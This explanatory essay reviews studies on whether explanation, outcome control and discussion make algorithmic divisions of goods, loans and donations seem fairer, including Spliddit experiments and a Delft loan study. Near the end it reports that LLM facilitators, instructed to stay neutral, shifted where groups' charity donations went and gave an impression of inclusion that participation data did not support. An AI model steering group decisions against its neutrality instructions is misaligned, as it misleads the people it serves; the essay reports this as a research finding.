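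A better form still wouldn't address the most common objection. Someone who thinks everyone should do the same number of chores can report accurately how much they dislike dusting and still disagree with Spliddit's definition of fairness, and no number they enter can express that disagreement.

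## Does explaining the division, or letting the group change it, make it seem fairer?

Explaining the division made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Fairness ratings clearly rose only after people had tried changing the division and discussed it as a group. Both results come from a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues that followed up on proposals from the 2017 paper.

In that earlier paper, Lee and Baykal called for forms that help people turn their preferences into numbers. They also wanted explanations that people could use. Spliddit's website set out the principles behind its algorithms, but participants struggled to make sense of the results, especially unexpected ones. They suggested that a group could treat the algorithm's division as a starting point for discussion, but warned that this would need care, because the first division people see can anchor everything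 they say afterwards. The 2019 experiment kept Spliddit's entry form and tested the other two ideas.

### The procedural justice framework

The work began when a city office in the United States asked for a tool to help nonprofit organizations share resources such as food donations fairly. Lee and colleagues turned to research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. Psychologists in this field have found that people may accept even an unfavorable result if they think the procedure was fair.

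The framework has two main parts, transparency and control. Transparency covers whether people know the rules, whether they think the rules suit the decision, whether the information used reflects the concerns of everyone affected, and whether anyone explains the result. People have process control if they can influence the evidence or the rules before the decision, and outcome control if they can change or reject the result afterward. Spliddit gives people some process control, since they enter their own points, but no outcome control.

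Four principles apply at every stage:

- Consistency means applying the same rules to everyone, every time.
- Competency means that the decision-maker seems qualified.
- Benevolence means that the decision-maker seems to care about people's needs and to be trying to be fair.
- Voice is the chance to give an opinion, even after the decision.

Lee and colleagues don't assume that transparency makes a procedure seem fair, because someone who understands a rule may decide it is a bad one.

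### The experiment

Seventy-one people in 23 groups of two to seven divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they took home. They entered their points without talking, saw who got what, and rated how fair the result was on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants then saw an illustrated, step-by-step account of how the algorithm worked, followed by an outcome explanation. The outcome explanation was a table with a column for each person and a row for each item. It showed everyone's points, highlighted the items each person had received, and gave each person's points total. Participants then rated the same division again.

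In the last phase, each person could move items by clicking on the table and see the point totals change. The group then discussed the division in front of a shared screen and either kept it or agreed on a new one. After a third round of ratings, the researchers interviewed everyone separately.

Lee and colleagues split people by their first rating. They labeled those who gave a 6 or 7 "initially fair" and everyone else "initially less fair", including people who chose 5 ("somewhat fair").

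| Mean fairness rating | People | Result only | After explanation | After changes and discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own result, initially fair | 44 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own result, initially less fair | 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own result, everyone (calculated here) | 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result, initially fair | 28 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, initially less fair | 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
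| Group's result, everyone (calculated here) | 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The rows for everyone are weighted means. After the explanation, the average rating fell by 0.2 for people's own results and rose by 0.25 for the group's. After the last phase, both averages rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points, which brought them close to the discussion groups' rating of 6 in the kitchen experiment. Lee and colleagues don't report significance tests for these changes.

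Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. Lee and colleagues say that the other groups also came to see it as fair, but they don't give separate ratings for those groups.

### What people learned from the table

The table cleared up a misunderstanding for some people. One woman had received more items than the other person and wondered if he had given them to her because she was a woman. The table showed that he had wanted only certain kinds of snack. Another participant felt sorry for a man who had received two items she didn't want, until she saw how many points he had given them.

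Forty-two people said the table helped them see how their entries had shaped the result, and many of them felt partly responsible for it. Twelve, including one who said "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," blamed any unfairness on the participants rather than the algorithm.

That conclusion can be wrong. In the complaint that led Spliddit to change its goods rule, all three people had identical entries, so only the rule could explain the lopsided division. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that shifting responsibility to the users may or may not be desirable, depending on how well the algorithm performs. They add that their table may have encouraged this shift by showing the inputs and outputs but not the algorithm.

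The table also made some people less satisfied. Thirty people objected to unequal points totals, such as one person having about a third as many points as the others. Fifteen people who got their first choice had assumed everyone else did too, and lowered their ratings when they learned otherwise. This fits the pirate experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, in which people were more likely to accept their share when they didn't know how much the others valued the treasure.

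But points totals are a poor measure of who did well, because they partly reflect how people filled in the form. Suppose one person puts all 1,000 points on a chocolate bar and gets it, while another spreads 1,000 points evenly over eight items and gets two of them. Their totals are 1,000 and 250. The second person looks badly treated, but has twice as many items and may be happy with them. Several participants noticed that others had used very different strategies. Envy-freeness doesn't depend on comparing different people's totals, but the table made them easy to compare by showing them side by side.

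Eight people disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness once they understood it. One would have preferred a smaller gap between the highest and lowest totals, even if the totals were lower. He objected to the product rule only when he saw its results for his group, not when he read about it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining the rules alone did not increase perceived fairness. They base this on the interviews, because nobody rated the division after reading about the algorithm but before seeing the table. They connect the finding with René Kizilcec's 2016 study of peer grading. In that study, explaining how the system adjusted grades increased students' trust, but showing them the original grades and the adjustments reduced trust among those whose grades were lower than expected.

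### What people gained from trying to change the division

Seventeen people said that trying alternatives convinced them the algorithm's division might be the best available. One found that every change she tried lowered the totals, and decided that "there's not a better way to arrange it."

This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The product rule's divisions are always efficient, so people who compare alternatives by points totals will find that any change that raises one person's total lowers someone else's. They can't judge from this whether the change is worth making.

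The discussion gave people information that the table couldn't. Forty-five participants said it helped them understand the others' preferences more deeply, and 26 valued being acknowledged. In one group, a woman explained that she wanted a particular item for her flight, and another member decided she should have it. When another participant missed out on her favorite item, a member of her group offered her two others. She didn't want them, but the offer made her feel better about the result.

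Some people tried to speak up for whoever had the lowest total, and 22 talked about using the table to redistribute items. But seeing the totals could also discourage changes. In one group, a person who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more and was happy to accept. Then a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The recipient became uncomfortable, and the group kept the division as it was.

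Eleven people found it hard to go against the totals, and seven found it hard to complain when they had done well according to their own numbers. Lee and colleagues suggest showing the totals less precisely, for example as circles of different sizes, so that people don't worry about a difference of 50 points out of 1,000.

### Did control improve fairness for everyone?

Lee and colleagues say that outcome control "universally improved perceived fairness". The table of ratings supports this only if the comparison starts after the explanation. People who were satisfied at first went from 6.50 to 5.89 and back to 6.48 for their own results, and from 6.36 to 6.14 and back to 6.36 for the group's. For them, the last phase made up for the damage done by the explanation. (They had little room to rise any higher.)

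Ratings from the people who were less satisfied at first rose by 1.66 points for their own results and 1.86 for the group's. But not all of them ended up seeing their own result as fair by the paper's original cutoff. For 27 whole-number ratings to average 5.22, at least five must have been 5 or lower.

Splitting people by their first rating also creates a statistical problem called regression to the mean. Each rating depends partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading of the question. A group chosen for high ratings will include some people whose answers were unusually high that time, so its average will tend to fall when they answer again, and the average of a group chosen for low ratings will tend to rise. This could produce much of the "mixed" effect of the explanation, in which the satisfied people's ratings of their own results fell by 0.61 and the others' rose by 0.48.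 The interviews show that some people did change their minds because of the table, but the ratings can't show how many.

Regression to the mean can't explain the final increase, because it doesn't raise the average across all 71 people. That increase is the best evidence that something in the last phase helped.

It is much harder to say what made the division seem fairer. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so nobody could change the division without first seeing the explanation. After answering the same questions three times, people may also have guessed that the new features were supposed to help, though repetition alone didn't raise ratings in the kitchen experiment. Most importantly, people got the chance to discuss the division at the same time as the power to change it. Since most groups changed nothing and many people praised the discussion, I would not be surprised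 if talking accounted for most of the effect. Testing this would require some groups that could talk but not change the division, and others that could change it without talking.

### Separating explanation from control

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an experiment at Delft University of Technology that avoids some of these problems. They asked 267 people online to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. Each person read one of 24 versions of the story, chosen at random. The versions differed in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal.

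The explanation gave the weight of each factor and described what would have led to approval. It raised ratings of the information Kim received. The right to appeal raised ratings of the procedure's fairness, whether Kim could send new information to the same system or ask a different person to make a new decision. The explanation had no detectable effect on the size of that increase. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the fairness ratings, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

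The result for appeals is partly due to the questionnaire, because one of its seven questions about the procedure asked whether the decision could be corrected. Appeals made the biggest difference on that question. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of how much voice Kim had averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. People apparently didn't think that a right to object after the decision gave Kim a say in it, and many wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person.

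The Delft results support Lee's distinction between transparency and control, and suggest that offering an appeal can help even if nobody uses it. But Kim was dealing with a bank alone, while Lee's participants shared power with the others in the room, and one person's gain could come out of someone else's share.

In a later experiment, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested some of the framework's four principles more directly. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, they asked 223 people about a policy enforced by humans, algorithms or both. Who made the decisions affected the decision-maker's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. It affected perceived fairness through perceived ability and integrity, which gives some support to Lee's principle of competency but less to benevolence.

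### Is higher perceived fairness a good goal?

Perceived fairness matters because people are more likely to keep to an agreement they think is fair, and because a low rating can alert a designer to a real fault, such as a confusing form. When friends divide snacks, it also seems that their opinion should count if anyone's does.

A designer can raise the rating without improving the division. Lee and colleagues warn that letting people explore alternatives could create an illusion that an algorithm is fair. They also worry that designers who know transparency can lower the ratings given by people who receive less might show those people less information rather than treat them better. Based on the 2019 ratings, a company that cared only about how people rated their own results would have done better to leave out the table than to show it without the discussion.

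Something similar happened in a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind, where language models ran the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three decide how to split donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. The paper's two studies had 879 participants, counting 33 repeat entries. In each of three rounds, people proposed a split on their own, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then gave a final answer. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the real donations.

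The second study, with 675 participants, compared discussions without a facilitator to discussions facilitated by one of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarized what people had said, while the other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing too quickly.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarizing | Problem-spotting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
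| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

People clearly preferred having a facilitator, and often explained that it had made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was no more equal, and agreement did not rise significantly. Agreement had little room to rise, since at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Parisi and colleagues call the impression of greater inclusion an "illusion of inclusion". Even this impression was limited, because people didn't report feeling more heard when asked directly after each round.

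The facilitators did affect where the money went. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting version than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing version. The researchers had told both versions to stay neutral. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the models made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them, which is similar to the anchoring Lee and Baykal had warned about. This analysis was exploratory, and a different split isn't necessarily worse, but most people would want to know that a supposedly neutral facilitator had changed where their donation went.

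The Delft researchers suggest a better goal, which is for people to see a system as fair when it really is fair. That requires a standard other than the ratings, and people disagree about what it should be. Still, a useful experiment would be to give some groups a deliberately bad division and see whether the explanation makes it seem less fair, as a good explanation should. By that measure, Lee's table may have worked when some people's ratings dropped after they saw it, at least where the unequal totals reflected a real difference in how well people had done.
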